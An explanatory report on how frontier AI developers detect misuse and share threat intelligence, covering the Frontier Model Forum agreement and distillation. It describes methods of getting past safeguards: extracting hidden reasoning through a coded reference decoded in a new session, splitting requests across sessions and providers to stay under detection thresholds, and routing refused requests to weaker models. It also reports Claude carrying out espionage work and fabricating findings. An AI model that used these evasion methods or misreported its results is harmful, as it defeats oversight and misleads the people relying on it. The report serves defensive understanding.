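# Threat intelligence sharing among frontier AI developers

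## What is threat intelligence at an AI company?

Threat intelligence is assessed information about who is attacking or misusing a system, how they do it, and what a defender can do about it. The practice developed in computer security, where banks, software vendors and governments use it to protect their networks. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train and operate the most capable AI models, now also use it to find out who uses their models to do harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had been publishing reports on such misuse for two years when it released *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Threat Intelligence team for the same work.

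Most of what a developer's systems record has to be assessed before it becomes intelligence. An indicator is an observable trace of an attacker, such as an internet address, an account detail or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A misuse signal is evidence in the developer's own traffic that a user may be trying to do something harmful. Somebody has to decide whether an indicator or signal is real, how serious it is and who must deal with it, which security teams call triage.

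Developers see some kinds of harm unusually early. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a social media company usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, while Anthropic can see the operators planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the material. After the material leaves Claude, Anthropic can no longer see it and depends on public sources and other companies' data.

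### The path of a case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. A case from May 2026 shows how the steps work together and how little a ban can resolve.

Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus with no licensed treatment. The experiments would have altered how easily the virus spreads and how well it escapes the immune system. A classifier, an automated filter that runs alongside the model, blocked every exchange connected with these requests, which started an investigation. Reviewers continued it because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute.

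Investigators traced the request to an intermediary platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform tunnelled its traffic through US servers and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of the conversations. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic linked many of the users to civilian and military institutions but did not publish their names or countries, and it does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

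The company then banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI labs and with governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was building the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed it to send biology questions to models with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic continues to ban accounts it can connect to the group and to use what it learns to develop new detection measures. It made the case public on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

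Cases can also begin outside the developer. A tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to an account producing Russian state-aligned radio content in the Central African Republic. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute whose website carried copied academic work.

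Few accounts can receive as much attention as the chikungunya platform did. Anthropic used 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 in one study of attack methods. Campaigns to copy a model involve far more accounts, and OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Many suspicious-looking accounts are also harmless. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

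Attribution, or identifying who is behind an operation, is often incomplete. Technical skill used to be a clue because only well-funded groups could run large campaigns, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable now that a lone operator can delegate the skilled work to a model. Operators' own claims can also mislead analysts. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a campaign that OpenAI traced to Russia without naming the people ultimately responsible. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved, so an analyst who trusted their internal reports would have overstated what they had done.

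The developer must also decide whom to tell. When Anthropic shut out suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, it contacted victims, authorities and industry partners. Deciding whether to tell the police about a user who may be planning violence is harder. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over violent content, and about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not call the police because, as it later wrote to a Canadian minister, it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since promised to notify police of credible threats even when the user names neither a target nor a time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will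 notify authorities of credible threats*.

### What one company can tell another

Four kinds of information come out of this work. They differ in who can act on them and in how long they stay useful.

Indicators and actor profiles help anyone who runs a service that the same actor uses. After finding a China-based studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published the studio's domains, a network address and its app package names. With details like these, another AI developer can search its accounts, a hosting company can cut off a server, and an app store can remove the apps.

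Such traces quickly become outdated. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild it until the products could not. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lost a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to a ban and quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. A profile of an actor's habits and aims should stay useful for longer, since a method is harder to change than an address, but the time to act on it can still be short. One criminal group found a way into an AI vendor's systems and then tried much the same method on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, so a warning sent a week after the first of those attempts would have come too late for all of them.

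A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is an input or procedure that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Only the developer of the affected model can repair its safeguards, but other developers have reason to test the same method on their own models. Two Chinese labs, Moonshot and DeepSeek, extracted Claude's hidden reasoning by saving a coded reference to it, opening a new session and inducing Claude to turn the reference back into text. OpenAI has tested its models against attacks that also aim to recover reasoning from an earlier request. OKDIARIO reports that these attacks had an average success rate of 54% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

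Information about a bypass therefore remains useful, to attackers as much as to defenders, until the developer has fixed every model still in service, including older ones. The importance of a bypass also depends on the tools attackers already have. A draft rating scale described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* measures what a bypass adds to those tools, so the same score may mean something different in 2028 than in 2026. Many people who find bypasses work outside the developers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, and argues that developers must give outsiders an effective way to report them.

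AI developers mostly have to rely on others to repair software flaws. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude to reverse-engineer the software of network appliances around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts, but to fix a flaw, the manufacturer has to write a patch and its customers have to install it. Until they do, anyone who learns of the flaw can use it. Finders and manufacturers therefore often agree on an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date so that those affected can fix it first. Even after the patch is published, criminals race to attack systems that haven't been updated.

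Findings about dangerous capabilities concern how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Under the safety frameworks described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), each developer sets capability thresholds for its own models in advance, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. A developer can use another company's findings to decide what to test for, but it still needs to run the tests itself.

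These findings go out of date over months as new models arrive. Anthropic's evaluations showed that its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer give that assurance for its current models. The old results still matter wherever an old model remains available. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked one researcher working on bird flu, who instead used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5 for several weeks. Because Anthropic knew what those models could do, it could judge that the researcher had received limited help.

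### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes between three terms that people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
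|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

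In the dating-app case, the studio used Claude for its invented personas and other companies' models for reply suggestions and pictures. Anthropic shared with those companies the details relevant to them.

The Tumbler Ridge case comes close to incident reporting, because after the shooting OpenAI told the Canadian police and government about the account it had banned. An incident report in the Forum's full sense would go to a designated body under criteria set in advance, usually by law, whereas in June 2025 OpenAI had only its own threshold to apply.

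The ShinyHunters case is a good example of response. Anthropic cut off the attackers and worked with authorities, other companies and victims to limit the damage. Information had to move between all of them, and the Forum likewise describes response as multi-directional in its slides of the same title for a workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards institute.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep the three apart mainly because a company will say less to its peers if its remarks can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Overly broad reporting duties can also flood a regulator with minor notices. The Forum therefore prefers voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. Its members would bear the reporting duties, so they have an interest in this division, but their argument can still be judged on its merits. One drawback is that a regulator that received only formal reports would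 miss many early warnings unless someone chose to pass them on.

### When several companies hold the same case

Threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI found with a Chinese influence operator. Two or more developers can then each have evidence of part of the same operation.

AI companies may repeat each other's triage. For example, when an outside researcher sends the same safeguard bypass to four companies, or the same criminal group appears in the traffic of three, each company assigns an analyst who starts from the beginning. To avoid this, companies need deduplication, which means recognising that two reports describe the same thing and handling them as one case.

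Developers' actions may also conflict. A ban alerts the operator that somebody has noticed them. If another developer is watching the same group to identify its members, the ban may end that investigation early or push the group's traffic onto the other developer's models without warning. Deconfliction means checking planned actions against those of other defenders to avoid such conflicts.

The companies may also interpret the same events differently. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's internal label for an actor. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the actor to a group known as Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026, Microsoft described one of the methods involved under the name CaptiveCrunch. An analyst who knows only one of these names can read all the reports and still count three separate threats. Situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening,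 what it means and what is likely to happen next, depends on someone connecting these names in time for each company to act.

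## What does a developer miss when it sees only its own users?

A developer can search its own accounts and conversations, but it has no record of what the same people do with another company's model. OpenAI acknowledged this in June 2025, when it called itself "only one part of the world of AI" and welcomed threat reports from Google and Anthropic because they gave a more complete view of the threats. How much a developer misses depends on how often attackers use several companies' models and whether any one company sees enough to become suspicious.

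### Actors who use several models

In 2024, OpenAI disrupted a covert influence operation that it called A2Z. The following year, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that used Claude, and OpenAI realised from Anthropic's report that the same actor was behind both. When OpenAI announced the link in October 2025, it thanked Anthropic for its "timely and detailed reporting". Any other developer could have read the same report, so the case supports publishing findings as much as sharing them privately.

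In Kenya, the link came from OpenAI, which privately told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption. Anthropic searched its own accounts and found someone using Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments. The posts praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise and claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic concluded that the campaign had not reached any real audience, so the tip probably prevented little immediate harm.

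The Kenyan campaign is one of nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic found seven of them through its own investigations and detection systems, one through the tip from the Wagner researchers, and one through OpenAI. If these cases are typical, a developer finds most of its cases itself, and a competitor's tip occasionally adds another. The count leaves out any operations that nobody found.

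Other actors use different companies' models for different tasks, which can make the activity at any one company look harmless. The dating-app studio used Claude to send roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and used other companies' models for reply suggestions and pictures. Even Anthropic, which handled the conversations, found that the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app and that no single exchange revealed the fraud. The supplier of the image model presumably saw little more than requests for portraits, and would have struggled to recognise a scam without Anthropic's information.

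Developers often learn that their users also use other models only from hints in the users' prompts. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image descriptions. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the operator probably took the descriptions to other developers' models. Similarly, a likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for another company's video model. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the actors in OpenAI's October 2025 cases typically made plans with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry them out.

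A developer may also need information from outside the AI industry. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that were writing phishing emails and debugging malware. The users had asked ChatGPT about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or which model they used. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had studied the attacks from the victims' side. Using their reports, OpenAI matched some of the code to known malware and found that an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

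Google has more of this outside evidence within its own company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, Google's AI model, and on the work of Mandiant, its incident response business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that TEMP.Hex, a China-linked group, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on specific people, including targets in Pakistan. Google did not see the research lead directly to an attack, but the group soon included similar Pakistani targets in its campaign. A company that saw only the prompts would have missed this later targeting.

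Stolen credentials create another shared problem. The criminals who attacked about thirty AI companies had earlier tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its access keys for several AI providers. Anyone using those keys looks like the vendor to the providers. If one provider discovers the theft, it can warn the others whose keys were in the same system. Without a warning, they may keep treating the thief as a paying customer.

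### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of AI misuse so far involved only one developer's model, as far as is publicly known. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on Claude that turned out to be an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002. The operators told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, they tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

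The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming and running commands, for most stages of the attacks, from surveying the targets' systems to preparing stolen data for removal. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

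Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. It also added new classifiers to detect similar misuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November, about two months after it first detected the activity. A developer that depended on public reports could not have started looking for the same method on its own models until then.

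Some outside security researchers doubted the account, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators, so other defenders could not check its claims against their own logs. Some also questioned how new the attack was, since the group relied mostly on common hacking tools. The estimate of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret because it comes from Anthropic's own analysis, and the share of work Claude did doesn't show much about how difficult that work was. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

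These objections cast more doubt on how much the AI achieved on its own than on whether the campaign took place. For many of its newer cases, Anthropic has since published addresses, domains and malware names that other defenders can check. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored". This is more cautious than its original description, but Anthropic uses the same phrase for other groups in that report.

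A developer can give others information they can't get on their own. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see that one group was attacking about 30 targets, while each target could at best see the attack on its own network. Other developers also had reason to want details, because safeguard bypasses can work on more than one company's model. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same method of operating among every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, so an early warning about it would have stayed useful after GTG-1002's accounts were gone.

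### Adding up weak signals

Actors already divide their work to avoid detection within a single service. A weapons cell in Yemen spread its requests over many Claude sessions so that no single session revealed what it was building. An Iranian malware developer used free accounts across 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of that developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic could connect these sessions and accounts because they were all on its own service, but no single company can connect work that an actor divides between companies.

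Suppose three developers each raise an alarm when a user sends 50 suspicious requests in a month. An actor who sends 30 to each triggers no alarm, although the three have received 90 in total. The actor could send as many as 49 to each, or 147 in total, without triggering an alarm, and another 49 to each additional developer.

The developers could catch this actor by combining their counts if they could tell that the three accounts belonged to the same person. They would also need a new threshold, because harmless users' requests add up too. A security researcher who sends each developer 20 suspicious-looking requests would have a combined count of 60, which would trigger an alarm set at 50. An alarm set at 80 would not be triggered by the researcher but would still catch the actor.

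The right threshold depends on how many such requests harmless users send. Suppose that people doing legitimate security work send each developer 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm at 50 is then three standard deviations above their average. If they all use all three services, and their counts at the three vary independently, their combined average is 60 and the combined standard deviation is 10 × √3, or about 17. A combined alarm three standard deviations above the average would be set at about 112, which would still miss the actor with 90 requests. It would catch an actor who sends 40 to each developer, or 120 in total, even though 40 is too few to trigger any single developer's alarm.

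But if most legitimate users have an account with only one developer, the combined alarm can stay close to 50, and 90 requests stand out clearly. Combining counts is most useful when legitimate users rarely spread this kind of work over several companies. The threat reports do not include the figures needed to tell whether this is the case.

### The chance that somebody notices

Sharing can also help when one developer has strong evidence and the others have none. Suppose that three developers each have a 30% chance of detecting a particular actor, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss the actor is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 66%.

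At least one of the three developers detects the actor 66% of the time, whether or not they share intelligence. Sharing changes how many of them can act. Without sharing, each developer knows about the actor 30% of the time, so an average of 0.9 developers can act. If the first to detect the actor always warns the other two, and they can find the actor's accounts from the warning, each developer knows 66% of the time and the average rises to almost two.

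This calculation is optimistic because an actor who is hard for one developer to detect is probably hard for the others to detect too. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Every developer receives requests like these and will find them difficult to judge.

Suppose that half of all actors are careless and each developer detects them with probability 0.6. The other half are careful and nobody detects them. Each developer still detects 30% of actors overall. At least one of the three developers catches a careless actor with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, so together they catch only about 47% of all actors. The gain over a single developer has fallen from 36 percentage points to 17, and all of it comes from actors who were relatively easy to catch.

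For other degrees of correlation, let ρ be the correlation between any two developers' detections. In a simple model, all three developers get the same result with probability ρ and otherwise succeed or fail independently. The probability that at least one detects the actor is then 0.3ρ + 0.657(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between detectors (ρ) | At least one developer detects the actor | Gain over a single developer |
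|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 36 points |
| 0.2 | 59% | 29 points |
| 0.5 | 48% | 18 points |
| 0.8 | 37% | 7 points |
| 1 | 30% | none |

Other forms of correlation give somewhat different numbers, but the gain always disappears when the detectors all catch the same actors. Researchers have measured how much commercial threat feeds overlap, but the correlation between AI developers' detections is unknown. A developer should expect to learn most from a partner with a different kind of evidence. In OpenAI's phishing case, for example, Proofpoint and Volexity had studied the emails and malware that reached the victims.

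Sharing can spread mistakes as well as correct detections. If three developers each independently flag 1% of harmless users, and all three ban anyone whom one of them flags, almost 3% of harmless users lose access to all three services. A warning from another company is therefore a better reason to open an investigation than to ban somebody automatically.

### Models that nobody monitors

Even with perfect sharing, developers would miss some actors. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see the prompts or ban the user.

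A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work on Claude but did not affect the installed system. A Chinese defence researcher connected software for planning attacks on air defences to a model on an internal network. In both cases, Anthropic learned about the local model only because the person was also using Claude.

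An actor can also turn to such a model after another model refuses a request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI would probably have learned much less about it if the user had not kept returning for help with reports.

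Better sharing could push more actors towards these models, although many still seem to prefer the ones that developers monitor. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to write their posts. OpenAI could not determine why they had not used Chinese models. The virologists' platform described earlier went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude. Zhipu, a Chinese lab, was running a distillation campaign to copy the cyber skills of US models. When it encountered safeguards on one Claude model, it switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's, which it considered less well protected. Cooperation between developers can still help against actors who switch models in this way.

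### How companies choose what to publish

Almost all the public evidence of cross-company misuse comes from the companies themselves, and they decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. An actor who combines several models is a more interesting case than one who uses a single chatbot to write spam, so the reports may make the practice look more common than it is. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks and said it was increasingly finding actors who used multiple models, but it did not say how many of those networks did.

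Companies may also prefer to report cases that concern their own interests. The two campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report criticised AI data centres and US technology policy, and OpenAI connected the second campaign to a network of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI has an obvious interest in exposing both campaigns. But it also reported that neither had attracted much genuine engagement, so it is less likely to have exaggerated the threat.

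Other cases of one actor using several companies' models never appear in the reports because nobody has made the connection. OpenAI learned of the phishing group's interest in DeepSeek because the users asked ChatGPT about it. An actor who never mentions other models will look to each developer like someone who uses only that developer's models. To find out how common these actors are, the companies would have to compare the accounts they have banned and publish how many belong to the same people.

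## What do frontier developers share with one another now?

Six companies share threat intelligence through an agreement they signed in March 2025 as members of the Frontier Model Forum. They also warn each other directly, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the operator in Kenya. The Forum has published the agreement's main rules but very little about what its members have told one another.

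### The Forum's agreement

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), leading AI companies voluntarily committed to establish or join a forum for safety standards, which could also share information about emerging threats, including attempts to get around safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum the same month, but a sharing agreement took until March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent the preceding year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. During that year, it also tried out briefings on material that members had already published, and helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks from Anthropic and about OpenAI's threat reports.

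The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has piloted it among its members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented safety record and intends to contribute, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). xAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. When OpenAI could not tell whether a phishing group had taken its work to DeepSeek, it could not use this channel to ask DeepSeek.

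Members can share three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A member might share the name of a suspected actor, a method of attack or a set of indicators.
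- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or operating autonomously.

Much of what developers describe in their public threat reports seems to fall outside these categories. The Kenyan operator does not seem to have broken into a model or unlocked a dangerous capability, so OpenAI's tip would probably not have qualified. The dating-app fraud is a similar case. A security flaw in ordinary software is also out of scope, even if an AI model found it, because the first category covers only flaws in AI models.

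The Frontier Model Forum says it kept the scope narrow on purpose. It wants to connect the teams that build defences against a few severe risks, and it expects them to keep taking part only if most of what they receive is useful. The drawback is that companies have to handle fraud and propaganda cases some other way.

### What recipients may do with the information

The agreement also restricts how a company can use what it receives. The Forum lists nine permitted uses.

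| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection, collect indicators and profile threat actors |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to fix known safety gaps, for example with synthetic training data |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers attack the model |
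| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures for safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting unusual behaviour, unauthorised access and possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

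All nine are limited to safety and security, a restriction the Forum repeats in most of the entries. The Forum doesn't say which abuses the restriction is meant to prevent, but it does say that companies soon stop sharing if they fear a competitive disadvantage. Without these limits, a competitor could profit from the information.

The nine uses don't cover several things a recipient could do with shared information. If a developer warns the others that its unreleased model has become much better at finding security flaws, a competitor could use the warning to plan its own product launch. A collection of jailbreaks can include long examples of another company's model at work, which might be useful as training data. A company could also tell customers that a competitor's safeguards had failed. The last of the nine uses mentions only the recipient's own systems, so a member that receives a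 bypass can test it on its own models but has no stated permission to keep probing the sender's.

The line is harder to draw in training. A member may use shared information to generate examples that teach its model to refuse dangerous requests. But a model has to learn something about the subject to recognise a dangerous request, and the same examples could make it more capable. The sender would have trouble finding out if a recipient had exceeded the limits. The Forum's brief describes no audits or penalties, so the limits seem to depend mostly on the companies' trust in one another and on whatever remedies the unpublished agreement contains.

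### Results from the first year

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A repository can be more useful than a single report because a developer can test a new model against the whole collection before releasing it.

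The Forum also used the channel to develop material on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The material includes guidance on how models should respond to prompts about biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing whether they follow it. Common guidance could help against actors who try several models to get an answer, as the virologists' platform did, because that works only if the models differ in what they refuse.

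In February the Frontier Model Forum said it hoped to share more about its material on dual-use prompts later in the year. As of September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no document whose title mentioned dual-use prompts. The Forum may have decided to keep the material private, since it has said some of what it produces is too sensitive to release.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example. It has not published the number of reports, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or how many led to a fix or a ban. The annual report's page on information sharing contains no figures, and the Forum has not mentioned an independent check in any of its accounts.

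Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of working bypasses would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of reports and the typical delay between a discovery and a warning without revealing any bypass. The delay matters when criminals move from one AI company to the next within days, and nobody outside the Forum can tell whether a warning through its channel would arrive in time.

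The Forum is a small organisation. Its operating revenue for all its work was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, so its members' own security teams presumably do most of the investigating.

The Forum also plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It announced the plan in February 2026 and was still working on it in May. In June its executive director told a congressional subcommittee about a private channel that all six members had joined, but he mentioned no outside participants (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

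### Sharing about distillation

One operational use of the channel became public in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models. Hindustan Times carried the report as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

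The copying method is called distillation. A developer sends many prompts to a capable "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability for far less than it would cost to train a comparable model from scratch. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run or that fit on a phone.

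The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses its title to mean distillation by outsiders who covertly collect a model's outputs, often in breach of the developer's terms of use. These outsiders especially want the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before its final answer, because a model trained on that reasoning can learn how to reach the answer. Companies usually hide the full reasoning from users for this reason.

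Each of the methods also has innocent uses, which makes distillation hard to detect. Researchers often ask a strong model to grade another model's answers and explain the grades. A lab that wants to copy the strong model can send the same requests and train on the explanations. A single request reveals little, so developers look for large volumes of requests. By pooling what they know, the companies hope to detect more campaigns, identify who is behind them and block the accounts.

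In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to obtain results from US models and was relying on distillation for a new version of its chatbot. The alleged scale is large, with nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one Alibaba-linked pool and thousands that OpenAI reportedly acts against every week.

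These figures show how many accounts the companies have found, but not how much the copying has helped Chinese labs. As of April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not produced evidence of how much of those labs' progress depends on distillation. Bloomberg reported an estimate by US officials that distillation costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars in annual profit, but it attributed the figure to one unnamed person and did not explain how the officials had calculated it.

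No public information shows whether the sharing has worked, either. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says the three companies announced plans to detect and publicly report Chinese efforts to steal their proprietary information. That goes further than the Bloomberg report, in which only OpenAI spoke on the record and nobody promised public reports. Bloomberg's sources said the exchange was still limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allows them to share about competitors. That uncertainty apparently remained in June, when Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

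### Security or market position?

The companies have a commercial reason to stop distillation. They have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, and they expect customers to pay for access to their models. Most Chinese labs release open-weight models that are cheaper to use. If a lab can copy a US model's abilities and offer them at a lower price, the US company may lose customers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work and that of other US labs.

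The companies reply that distillation also threatens security. Anthropic says the danger "extends beyond any single company or region", because a student model can learn another model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole describes two ways this could lead to cyberattacks on the United States. Foreign rivals could develop AI faster and pass the capabilities on to state hackers. They could also release the copied model openly, which would let criminals anywhere use it without safeguards to stop them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that some of the resulting models could have military applications.

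Some critics suspect that leading AI companies use safety to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has argued that their calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Similar concerns apply when companies pool information about their competitors, although neither man was talking about distillation.

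The way developers decide which distillation to allow gives these concerns some support. Bloomberg notes that AI labs sometimes let outside developers distil their models to build products that don't compete with them. Such a rule can forbid a harmless chatbot because it competes, and might allow a more dangerous product that doesn't.

The security argument is also incomplete. The Forum says distilled models learn little, if any, of the teacher's safety training, but its brief contains no measurements of how much they lose. A lab can add its own safeguards after distillation, or leave them out of a model it trained without copying. Nobody can monitor the users of a released open-weight model, whether or not it was distilled. Distillation adds to the risk by letting a lab reach a dangerous capability sooner and more cheaply than it would have on its own. How much sooner depends on how far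 the labs rely on distillation, which the US companies have not shown.

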